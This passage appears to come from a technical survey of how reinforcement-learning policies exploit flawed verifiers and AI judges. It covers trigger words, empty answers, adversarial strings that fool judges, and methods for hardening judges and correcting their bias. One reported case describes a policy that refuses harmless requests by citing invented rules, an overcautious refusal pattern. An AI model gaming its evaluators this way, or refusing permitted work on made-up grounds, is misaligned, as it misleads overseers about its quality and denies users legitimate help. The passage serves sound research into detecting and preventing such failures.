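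The estimated error rates may also be inaccurate. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on wrong answers they made by altering numbers in correct solutions, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

Both corrections assume that errors are random. They change how much each verdict counts, but the policy still gets a higher reward for an accepted answer than for a rejected one. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate. If the judge wrongly accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, a larger learning rate won't discourage the policy from using it.

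### Wrong answer keys that match the policy's mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested non-random errors by replacing correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers the model itself had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reduced average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when a tenth of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

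Average rates don't help. Suppose a tenth of the questions have a wrong answer key, and on each the key matches half of the policy's wrong answers. The verifier rejects every correct answer to these questions and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J for them is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the policy is equally accurate on all questions, J over the whole set is still 0.85. A correction based on the overall rates strengthens the signal slightly everywhere, including on the questions where the signal rewards mistakes.

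A wrong key does this damage only if the policy gives the matching answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the general point that a label influences training only if the current policy can produce answers that match it. A wrong key that repeats a common mistake rewards that mistake from the first training step.

Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

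### Injected triggers in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six decimal numbers. A simple program can check the answers exactly, so they knew the true accuracy at every step. In each run, they added one kind of error to the correct verifier. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question.

The table shows accuracy afterwards on 500 new questions. The measure is pass@1, the percentage of single answers that are correct.

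| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
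| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen lost at most 3.4 points from random errors, and OLMo lost up to 13.5. When the verifier rejected a common format, it did almost no lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid that format. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Accuracy then rose for both models, after a delay.

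Either keyword guaranteed that an answer would be accepted, but the two had very different effects. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem as usual. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer scored 1, so the advantages were zero and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Training reinforced this habit, which produced wrong answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

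In the "python" runs, the policy moved to where the judge's conditional bias was largest. Almost every answer it moved to was wrong but scored 1, so the judge overrated these answers by nearly the maximum possible amount. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why one trigger causes collapse and another a plateau

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of answers containing the trigger, calculated from the correct verifier's rewards. A positive value means that these answers tend to be better than others to the same question. The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time using a different three-token phrase as the trigger and a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 percent of answers.

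Four of the runs show the main patterns. Final accuracy is the share of answers that were correct at the end of the run.

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases come up naturally when the policy adds numbers correctly, so training made them more common and accuracy stalled. The third appears in the instructions, and the policy ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. The fourth had almost the same conditional advantage as the third but was half as common at the start. It faded before training could amplify it, and the policy learned to solve the problems about as well as with a correct verifier.

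Conditional advantage compares answers by their true quality, but training responds to the judge's score. By the rule given earlier, a trigger spreads at a rate proportional to its share of answers and to its score advantage over the average answer. A common trigger therefore spreads faster at first than a rare one with the same score advantage. Meanwhile, the policy is learning to solve the problems, which raises the average score of its other answers. If that average reaches the score of answers with the trigger before the trigger spreads, the trigger loses its advantage.

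The same rule fits another of their experiments, in which a trigger only sometimes made the verifier accept a wrong answer. When the trigger "python" worked 50 percent of the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. At 80 percent, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. The Qwen policy's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

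An invented output is almost never correct, so these answers score about 0.5 or 0.8 on average. That is higher than the policy's initial accuracy of about 20 percent, but solving the problem scores higher once accuracy passes 50 or 80 percent, respectively. When the trigger always works, no answer can score higher than one that uses it.

"Certainly" is different because the policy can use the word and still solve the problem. If every answer contains the word and the trigger works half the time, the verifier accepts all correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Its errors are then random, with J = 0.5, so the policy can keep learning. If the trigger always works, the verifier accepts every answer, J is 0, and learning stops. Accuracy did improve as the trigger became less reliable.

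A verifier's initial error rate can thus be misleading. Egashira and colleagues also took the verifier that accepted approximately correct numbers and halved its range, so it accepted errors in only one direction. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

For triggers that had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier on one step in ten let the policy reach most of the performance it had otherwise lost, but later. With the trigger "python", using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while using it on every second step prevented it.

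In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every answer the same score, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier. A policy's continued use of a trigger therefore does not show that its answers are wrong.

### Faulty unit tests that the policy did not learn to exploit

Verifiers used in practice also have systematic errors, but a policy may have no general way to exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unit tests, which check a program by running it on examples. MBPP, a standard set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version adds about 105 tests per task.

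Zhang trained three small models on 250 of these tasks. One set of runs rewarded the models for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and success criteria before collecting the data.

For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the original tests gave rewards 8.4 points higher than the extra tests did during training. On new tasks, however, the policies trained on the extra tests were only 0.2 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. After 400 steps, the share of accepted programs that were wrong was about the same as at the start.

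Zhang then trained the other two models for 800 steps, running each policy three times per model. False positives did not become more common in either. This evidence is fairly strong for deepseek-coder-1.3b but weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, where the experiment would have missed a four-point rise 63 percent of the time.

The faulty tests did harm on some tasks. Before training, Zhang had identified the tasks on which some of the model's programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On these tasks, 46 percent of the programs that earned a reward were false positives, compared with 2 percent on the rest. On close inspection, slightly under half of the main model's false positives were programs that were actually wrong. For the others, the error was often in the extra tests.

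Two features probably made these errors hard to exploit. A wrong program that passes the tests scores 1, the same as a correct one, so the policy gains nothing by replacing a correct program with a wrong one. And a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is of little use on another, whereas "Certainly" worked on every question.

The reward sometimes favoured wrong programs. In 12 percent of the main model's groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs had a positive advantage. This share didn't grow either. On most of the tasks Zhang examined for this, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. Larger or longer-trained models might still learn a more general way to pass weak tests.

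### Eight biases added to an AI judge

A judge that scores open-ended answers can have biases that apply to almost any prompt. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added four such biases, one at a time, to an AI judge that scored answers against a rubric. Depending on the bias, a second judge added 0.5 if the answer contained specific words, a blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, pairing each bias with two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

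The policy exploited the bias in six settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the table, exploitation starts at the step by which the bonus had noticeably raised the average score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a weaker one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

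| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing | – | Never |
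| HealthBench | Format | – | Never |

The policy generally took longer to exploit features that were more common in weaker answers. Improving at the task made such features rarer at first, which worked against the bonus. This pattern is only suggestive because it rests on six cases, but it agrees with the results on conditional advantage in arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not exploit the other two biases because the features were too rare in those datasets, and that it might have done so with longer training. Blessings, for instance, were the first feature the policy exploited in medical answers but never became common in the instruction-following tasks.

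Once exploitation began, the frequency of most features rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. The exception was the format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The likely reason is that the format was hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3-4B to include each feature, it produced the format 66 percent of the time and the other features 95 to 100 percent of the time. GRPO may also explain why a larger bonus didn't help. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which cancels much of the bonus's size if most of the variation in the group comes from the bonus.

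Of the three biases, the self-praise bonus took the policy longest to exploit and did the most harm. Training with the unmodified judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1, while with the two biases that the policy exploited much earlier, it ended at 43.2 and 44.4. A short trial run that ended at step 400 would have missed the self-praise exploitation.

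### What decides whether a policy exploits an error

In these experiments, whether the policy learned to exploit an error depended on how much the error raised an answer's score relative to other available answers, how often the policy initially produced the feature that triggered the error, and how easily it could learn to produce that feature more often.

The score advantage changes during training. A trigger that gets a high score half the time helps a policy that is right 20 percent of the time, but not one that is right 90 percent of the time, unless the policy can use the trigger and still be right. A judge may therefore be safe for a strong policy but unsafe for a weak one on the same task. The advantage must also carry over from one prompt to another, and faulty unit tests seem to have had so little effect because theirs did not.

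Starting frequency matters because training can't reinforce an answer the policy never writes. Egashira and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that had ruined the other two models had no effect. Small changes in the starting policy can remove this protection. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

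The other four cheated little or not at all, so a policy that has seen an exploit will not necessarily adopt it. Limited ability may be one reason. According to the survey, some policies are too weak to produce a trigger, and in the study by Wang and colleagues, a format that was difficult for Qwen3-4B spread slowly even with a large bonus. A more capable policy could exploit the same judge sooner.

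A developer can estimate the first two factors by sampling from the starting policy, as Egashira and colleagues did with 9,216 answers. But a sample of that size has only about a 9 percent chance of including a feature that appears in one answer in 100,000. A training run of 500 steps with 256 answers each has a 72 percent chance of producing that feature at least once, even if training doesn't make it more common. One occurrence may be too few for training to reinforce the feature, but a run long enough to produce several could reinforce an error that never appeared in the sample.

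## Adversarial answers and the judge's largest errors

An audit can completely miss an error if the answers that trigger it are rare enough, and it can miss some of a judge's largest errors this way. An adversarial answer gets a high score because its wording disrupts the judging, not because a reader would find it useful, so it can be worthless and still get full marks. By contrast, long or heavily formatted answers are common in most reference distributions, and a biased judge usually overrates them by only part of the scale.

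In an earlier example, a judge overrated one answer in 1,000 by 9 points, an error that an audit of a few hundred answers could easily miss. If only one answer in a million were overrated this much, these answers would add 0.000009 points to the average bias, so correcting for the average would leave their error almost unchanged. Best-of-16 would almost never sample one, but reinforcement learning samples far more answers and can make the few it finds more likely.

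### Universal phrases and a constant answer

Researchers found the first adversarial answers by deliberately searching for them. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that would raise the score of any text they were added to. They searched using a model with only 3 billion parameters, but the phrases also worked on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT, which gave top marks regardless of the text. The phrases didn't improve the texts, so the whole increase was judge error, and it was largest for the worst texts. The phrases were much less effective on judges that compared two texts than on judges that scored one text at a time.

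Later that year, a similar attack succeeded against a judge whose scores were corrected for a known bias. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same irrelevant answer to all 805 AlpacaEval instructions. They designed the answer to confuse the judge about which text it was judging, then tuned it automatically without using AlpacaEval's instructions.

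| Entry | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer, before tuning | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Constant answer, after tuning | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Best verified model at the time | 51.3% | 57.5% |

Zheng and colleagues assume that people would never prefer the constant answer, which seems safe. Its true win rate is then zero, and the length correction increased the judge's error from 76.9 to 86.5 points. They attribute the increase to the answer being short. The correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so when short answers win, the corrected win rate is even higher.

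This judge was not easy to fool in general. Constant answers that contained only self-praise or a request for a high score won less than 1 percent of the time, so a tester who tried only those would have concluded that the judge was safe.

### How ordinary training finds adversarial answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge only had to check whether the policy's answer to each question matched a reference answer.

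During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty. On 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of its answers consisted of the same two-word phrase, which would normally introduce a solution. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. They contained no solutions, but the judge accepted about 90 percent of them.

This judge would have scored well in an ordinary audit. Its Cohen's kappa with human experts was 0.88 on 500 normal answers. The policy probably found the weakness easily because the opener was already a common way to begin an answer, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it.

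Zhao and colleagues tested ten nearly empty answers, such as opening phrases and single punctuation marks, on judges from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these answers 66.8 percent of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted them 12.6 percent of the time. The rates were 14.6 percent for GPT-4o, 12.4 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0 percent for o1.

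Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges often solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, rather than the policy's answer, with the reference answer. Solving the question themselves also makes judges without an answer key reject correct answers to hard problems, as described earlier. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for the adversarial answers fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions.

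Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against the judge Qwen3-30B ten times on each of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They counted a run as a collapse if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 answers. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of the ten on GSM8K. Across all 20 runs, 88 percent of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

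The threshold is low, at 2.5 percent of answers. The judge wrongly accepted 236 and 275 answers in two of the GSM8K collapses and 5,629 in the third, or 70 percent of the policy's answers in that run.

### When the policy also fools the gold judge

A stronger judge might have caught a policy that wrote only openers or empty answers. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that stronger judges can fail too. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold judge to stand in for true quality, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

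The smaller judges were Qwen3 models of two types. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score directly. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

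With non-reasoning judges, the result was ordinary overoptimization. Most policies eventually got close to the maximum score from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but no size prevented it. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties of four strengths and, separately, rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt, but neither prevented the fall.

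With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't explain the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the largest non-reasoning judge did (0.88).

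Training with reasoning judges had succeeded by the study's own measure. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented rule against the request and praised its own refusal. In the published example, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The judge was already instructed to mark down answers designed to get a high score, and rewriting its instructions several times to counter this trick didn't help.

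The total judge error is the sum of two gaps. If g is the gold judge's score, then

s − r = (s − g) + (g − r)

Training against non-reasoning judges widened the gap between the training judge's scores and the gold judge's, which a gold-judge experiment can measure. Training against reasoning judges kept that gap small but widened the gap between the gold judge's scores and the answers' true quality. A gold-judge experiment can't measure this second gap because the gold judge's scores are used as the true values. An audit that used those scores as labels would have found little average bias in the policy trained against reasoning judges, even though its answers were nearly worthless.

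Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have caused this shift. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, the gold scores of policies trained against them fell, as they had with non-reasoning judges. A judge that closely imitates the gold judge probably makes fewer mistakes of its own but shares the gold judge's mistakes, so the largest errors left for the policy to exploit are ones that both judges make.

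The tricks also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 judges a model's answers against those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy won 89.6 percent of these comparisons, close to the 92.4 percent won by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8 percent. This policy made up requirements, and GPT-4.1 tended to mistake them for the user's own.

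Those win rates are corrected for style, mainly length and formatting. The table shows both policies' win rates with and without the correction, on the creative-writing prompts and on a second set of hard prompts, where the baseline was o3-mini.

| Judge used in training | Creative, raw | Creative, corrected | Hard, raw | Hard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores single answers | 85.6% | 89.6% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
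| Compares pairs | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 86.2% |

The correction raised one policy's win rates and lowered the other's, but neither policy's results came close to reflecting the quality of its answers. The second row also weakens the finding by Raina and colleagues that pairwise judges are hard to fool. Pairwise comparison protected well against a fixed phrase, but not against a policy trained on comparison outcomes.

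It is uncertain how often this would happen elsewhere. The Qwen policies did not reach similar win rates on Arena-Hard, and the reasoning judges that led to these tricks had all learned from the same gold judge. When the judge was the original Qwen3-4B, which lacked that training, the policies' gold scores improved only a little. The evidence that the answers were bad comes from the researchers' own reading rather than from human scores, though there is little doubt that refusing to write a harmless essay is a bad answer.

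### Hardening a judge against known failures

One defence is to train the judge on answers that have fooled it, or on similar ones, labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions, which usually says nothing about the answer, and added these sentences to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted their ten nearly empty answers only 0.1 percent of the time on average, though none of the ten was in its training data. It also agreed with human experts (kappa of 0.90), so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against this judge.

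Li and colleagues tested a hardened judge in training. They first searched for short strings that made judges accept wrong answers, then trained Qwen3-30B to reject them. When they repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with this judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. The average number of wrongly accepted answers per run fell from 655 to 42 on MATH and from 665 to 27 on GSM8K. A few very bad runs had inflated the original averages, but the medians also fell by about four fifths.

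The hardened judge also accepted far fewer empty answers, an exploit the search had not targeted. The total across all runs fell from 11,594 to 74. Training still did not go well in two of the ten hardened MATH runs, where the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average.

Li and colleagues then ran another search on two unhardened models, which produced 3,954 new strings, and tried these on four hardened judges. Depending on the judge, 9 to 31 percent of questions had at least one string that worked. For Qwen3-30B the figure was 10 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for an earlier set of strings that it also hadn't seen in training.

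This test is severe because it counts a question as a failure if any of nearly 4,000 strings works. A policy that tried one string at a time would succeed much less often. Searches run directly on two of the hardened judges found no working strings. The fresh strings show that hardening left some errors in place, but they don't show that a policy would find them.

Hardening in effect adds adversarial answers to the distribution on which developers train and test the judge. It can remove the errors they have found and similar ones, but nobody can measure how many other kinds remain. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the evidence that hardening works during training comes from only one policy paired with one judge.

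### Do searches predict what a trained policy will find?

A search can find strings that no policy would write. If a policy learns to write only one string, its KL divergence from the starting policy is

length in tokens × log(perplexity)

Perplexity measures how surprising the string is to the starting policy. A perplexity of 100 means the string is as improbable as if each token had been picked at random from 100 equally likely options. According to Li and colleagues, searches that follow a model's gradients produce strings with perplexities of a million or more. A seven-token string of that kind is at least 97 nats away from the starting policy. Their own search considers only text that is fairly likely under a language model, with perplexities of up to about 100, so its seven-token strings are at most about 32 nats away.

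Even this more realistic search predicted training results poorly. The table compares three judges that Li and colleagues had not hardened. It shows the share of MATH questions on which each judge wrongly accepted at least one string submitted as the entire answer.

| Judge | Questions on which a string worked | Result of training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
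| Omni-Judge | 99% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

The small policy did not exploit Omni-Judge because it never wrote the kind of string that the judge wrongly accepted. The judge rejected the empty and wrong answers that the policy did write. A different policy might write strings that the judge wrongly accepts.

When the policy's solution stopped before reaching an answer, General-Verifier often supplied an answer itself and then approved it. The search had not tested for this failure. About half of the 8,000 answers in each run were false positives.

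Zhao and colleagues had already exposed this weakness with a much simpler test, in which General-Verifier accepted a blank answer to 66.8 percent of MATH questions. Li and colleagues tried the same ten nearly empty answers on MATH, and none worked. The two teams may have prompted the verifier or read its verdicts differently. In this case, the robustness test's result depended heavily on details unrelated to the policy.

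Even for Qwen3-30B, where the search and training both showed that the judge was weak, they mostly found different weaknesses. The search found short strings, some of which imitated chat formatting. The policies wrote a few hundred answers of that type, but more than 11,000 empty ones.

Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also disagree on whether attacks on a judge predict what a policy will exploit. In one, simple patterns fooled verifiers that write out their judgment but not those that only output a score, and a policy exploited only the first type in training. In another, a model that scores each step of a solution resisted gradient-based attacks, but a policy trained on its scores still learned to exploit it.

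A successful search therefore proves that a large error exists, but not that a particular policy will find it. A failed search is weaker evidence, because it covers only the kinds of answers someone thought to try.

A short training run without a collapse is also weak evidence. Each of Li and colleagues' runs produced only 8,000 answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gold scores began to rise steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policy had already written at least 700,000 answers.

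## Estimating how the bias varies and correcting for it

A developer could estimate the bias separately for each kind of answer and subtract that estimate, instead of subtracting one average from every score. This can change which answers score highest. Statisticians in medicine and economics have long worked on the similar problem of estimating how much a treatment helps different kinds of people.

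### Average and conditional effects

In a randomized trial, the average treatment effect is the mean outcome of the people who got the treatment minus the mean outcome of those who didn't. The conditional effect is the same difference among people with characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) the outcome without it. If τ(x) varies with x, the treatment effects are heterogeneous.

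Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in younger patients and by 2 in older ones. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 6 points. In a town where 90 percent of the patients are older, the average effect is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points. The trial's average was correct for its own patients, and the drug has the same effect within each age group in the town, but the town's average is lower because more of its patients are older.

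A judge's average bias depends on the mix of answers the optimized policy produces, just as a drug's average effect in a town depends on who lives there. But a town's residents aren't chosen by how they respond to the drug, whereas optimization favours answers partly because the judge overrates them. The change in the mix is therefore usually worse than a random one.

### Treatment effects and measurement errors

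Adding markdown to an answer is a treatment in the strict sense. In medicine, researchers see only one of the two outcomes for each patient, but a tester can show a judge the same answer with and without markdown, as Soumik did. This measures markdown's effect on the judge's verdict, which isn't necessarily an error, since markdown may also improve the answer. The effect on judge error is the effect on the score minus the effect on true quality. GPT-4o chose the markdown version in 53 percent of the pairs that people also judged, close to the human rate of 57 percent, so its preference on those pairs shows little sign of error.

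The gap e = s − r is the difference between a judge's score and a human's score for the same answer, and both scores are known when the answer is labelled. An ordinary regression of e on the features of the prompt and answer therefore estimates the conditional bias. Although e is not a treatment effect, methods for finding variation in treatment effects also work here, usually in a simpler form.

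Whether a feature causes the bias or only correlates with it matters when a policy changes its answers. Suppose a judge overrates long answers only because they tend to sound more confident. Subtracting the average error of long answers makes the bias zero for both long and short answers on the reference distribution. But a policy that learns to write short, confident answers still gets undeserved credit, because length did not cause the bias. To measure the effect of length itself, a tester needs pairs of answers that differ only in length.

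Comparing average errors between groups can also misestimate the size of a bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) studies whether judges favour their own answers. It models a judge's score as a constant, plus a slope times the human score, plus a bonus γ for the judge's own answers. The full model also has a term for answers from the judge's model family.

In one illustration, the slope is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the judge's own answers are worth 1.0 and another model's are worth 0.5, it scores them 1.05 and 0.40. The average errors, +0.05 and −0.10, differ by 0.15, which is less than γ because the judge also understates high quality. Without human scores, the whole 0.65 difference between the judge's scores might look like favouritism.

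Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted the model to 5,364 answers by nine language models, with three people rating each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

### Why the most extreme groups look too extreme

A researcher who tries enough subgroups will find some with large effects by chance. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) reports that medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration therefore require trials to name their subgroups in advance. Economists have been less strict, and 76 of 189 trials in leading economics journals reported at least one subgroup analysis.

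The optimizer's curse is a problem here too. Suppose a developer sorts 2,000 labelled answers into 20 kinds of 100 each, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated bias for each kind is its average error, which has a standard error of 0.1. Even if the true bias is zero for every kind, the largest of the 20 estimates averages 0.19. If the true biases vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest estimate averages 0.26, half of which is due to chance.

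The developer can solve this problem by picking the most extreme kind with one set of labels and measuring its bias with a fresh set. The second estimate is then right on average.

But a correction based on the second set of labels can still mislead a policy. Suppose the developer estimates all 20 biases with a standard error of 0.1 and subtracts the estimates. Each kind's corrected score is then off by the error in its estimate. If all the kinds are equally good and the policy can write any of them, optimization favours the kind whose bias was underestimated the most, which the corrected score still overrates by 0.19 on average. Splitting the labels doesn't help, because this selection happens after the estimates are final. Four times as many labels would halve the error.

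### Causal forests

Choosing 20 kinds in advance requires knowing which features matter. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed a method that finds the groups from the data. For judge errors, the simpler version of their method, a regression forest, is enough:

1. Draw a random subsample of the labelled answers and divide it into two halves.
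2. In the first half, find the feature and cut-off that best separate high errors from low ones, such as "longer than 400 words". Split the answers there, then split each part again in the same way until the groups are small.
3. Estimate each group's bias as the mean error of the second-half answers that fall into it.
4. Repeat with many subsamples. The estimate for a new answer is the average over all these trees.

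Wager and Athey call such a tree honest because it never uses the same label both to choose the groups and to estimate their biases. A causal forest estimates treatment effects the same way, except that step 3 subtracts the mean outcome of untreated people in each group from the mean outcome of treated people in that group.

Honesty leaves each tree fewer labels for choosing splits and fewer for making estimates, although a label used for one purpose in one tree can be used for the other in another tree. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) left honesty out of its main simulations because honesty requires large samples, and cites an earlier simulation in which ordinary forests did better. But Wager and Athey found that honest trees can also be more accurate than ordinary ones.

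The forest's estimates provably approach the true conditional values and come with valid confidence intervals, provided that the values change smoothly with the features and no region of the feature space is nearly empty. Optimization can violate the second condition by moving a policy to answers that the starting policy almost never wrote, where the forest has few or no labels.

Having many features also makes the bias harder to estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a classic result that, in the worst case, the error in estimating a function from N labeled examples shrinks no faster than N^(−p/(2p + d)), where d is the number of features and p measures how smooth the function is. With p = 2, halving the error takes 8 times as many labels if there are two features and 4,096 times as many if there are 20. The numerical representations that language models compute for a text often have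 thousands of dimensions.

### Sorted groups

Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore estimate only averages within groups, which is less ambitious. To apply their method to a judge, the developer splits the labelled answers into two parts and trains any machine-learning model on the first part to predict the judge's error from the features. The developer then uses this model to sort the second part by predicted error, divides it into, say, five equal groups, and computes the average actual error in each.

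These averages are meaningful even if the model predicts badly, because they come from labels held out from training. A useless model would produce five groups with similar averages. The model can also rank the groups in the wrong order, and *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) stresses that the group with the highest prediction need not have the largest true effect.

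If the averages clearly differ, the next step is to compare the features of the top and bottom groups. The answers with the largest errors might be longer, for example, or come mostly from hard problems.

A single random split can give a favorable result by chance, and an analyst might be tempted to keep trying splits until one gives the expected result. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure over many random splits, report the median estimates, and adjust the confidence levels to account for the splitting.

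With 2,000 labels and an error standard deviation of 0.5, each fifth of the second part contains 200 answers, and its average error has a standard error of 0.035. This is precise enough to detect broad variation, such as a difference of 0.2 between the top and bottom fifths. But each average covers a large, mixed group, and a policy can move to a small part of it.

### Corrections that hold for many policies at once

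To correct a score for policies that don't exist yet, one can require its errors to average zero under many different weightings of the reference answers. Let C be a collection of weighting functions c(x, y). A score is multiaccurate over C, with tolerance α, if

|E₀[c(x, y) × e(x, y)]| ≤ α for every c in C

where E₀ is the average over the reference distribution. If c is 1 for long answers and 0 for all others, the condition limits how much long answers contribute to the average bias. Multicalibration is stronger, and requires the same within every band of scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9.

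Algorithms for both repeatedly search C for a weighting under which the errors don't average to zero and adjust the scores to remove that error, stopping when they find no violation larger than α.

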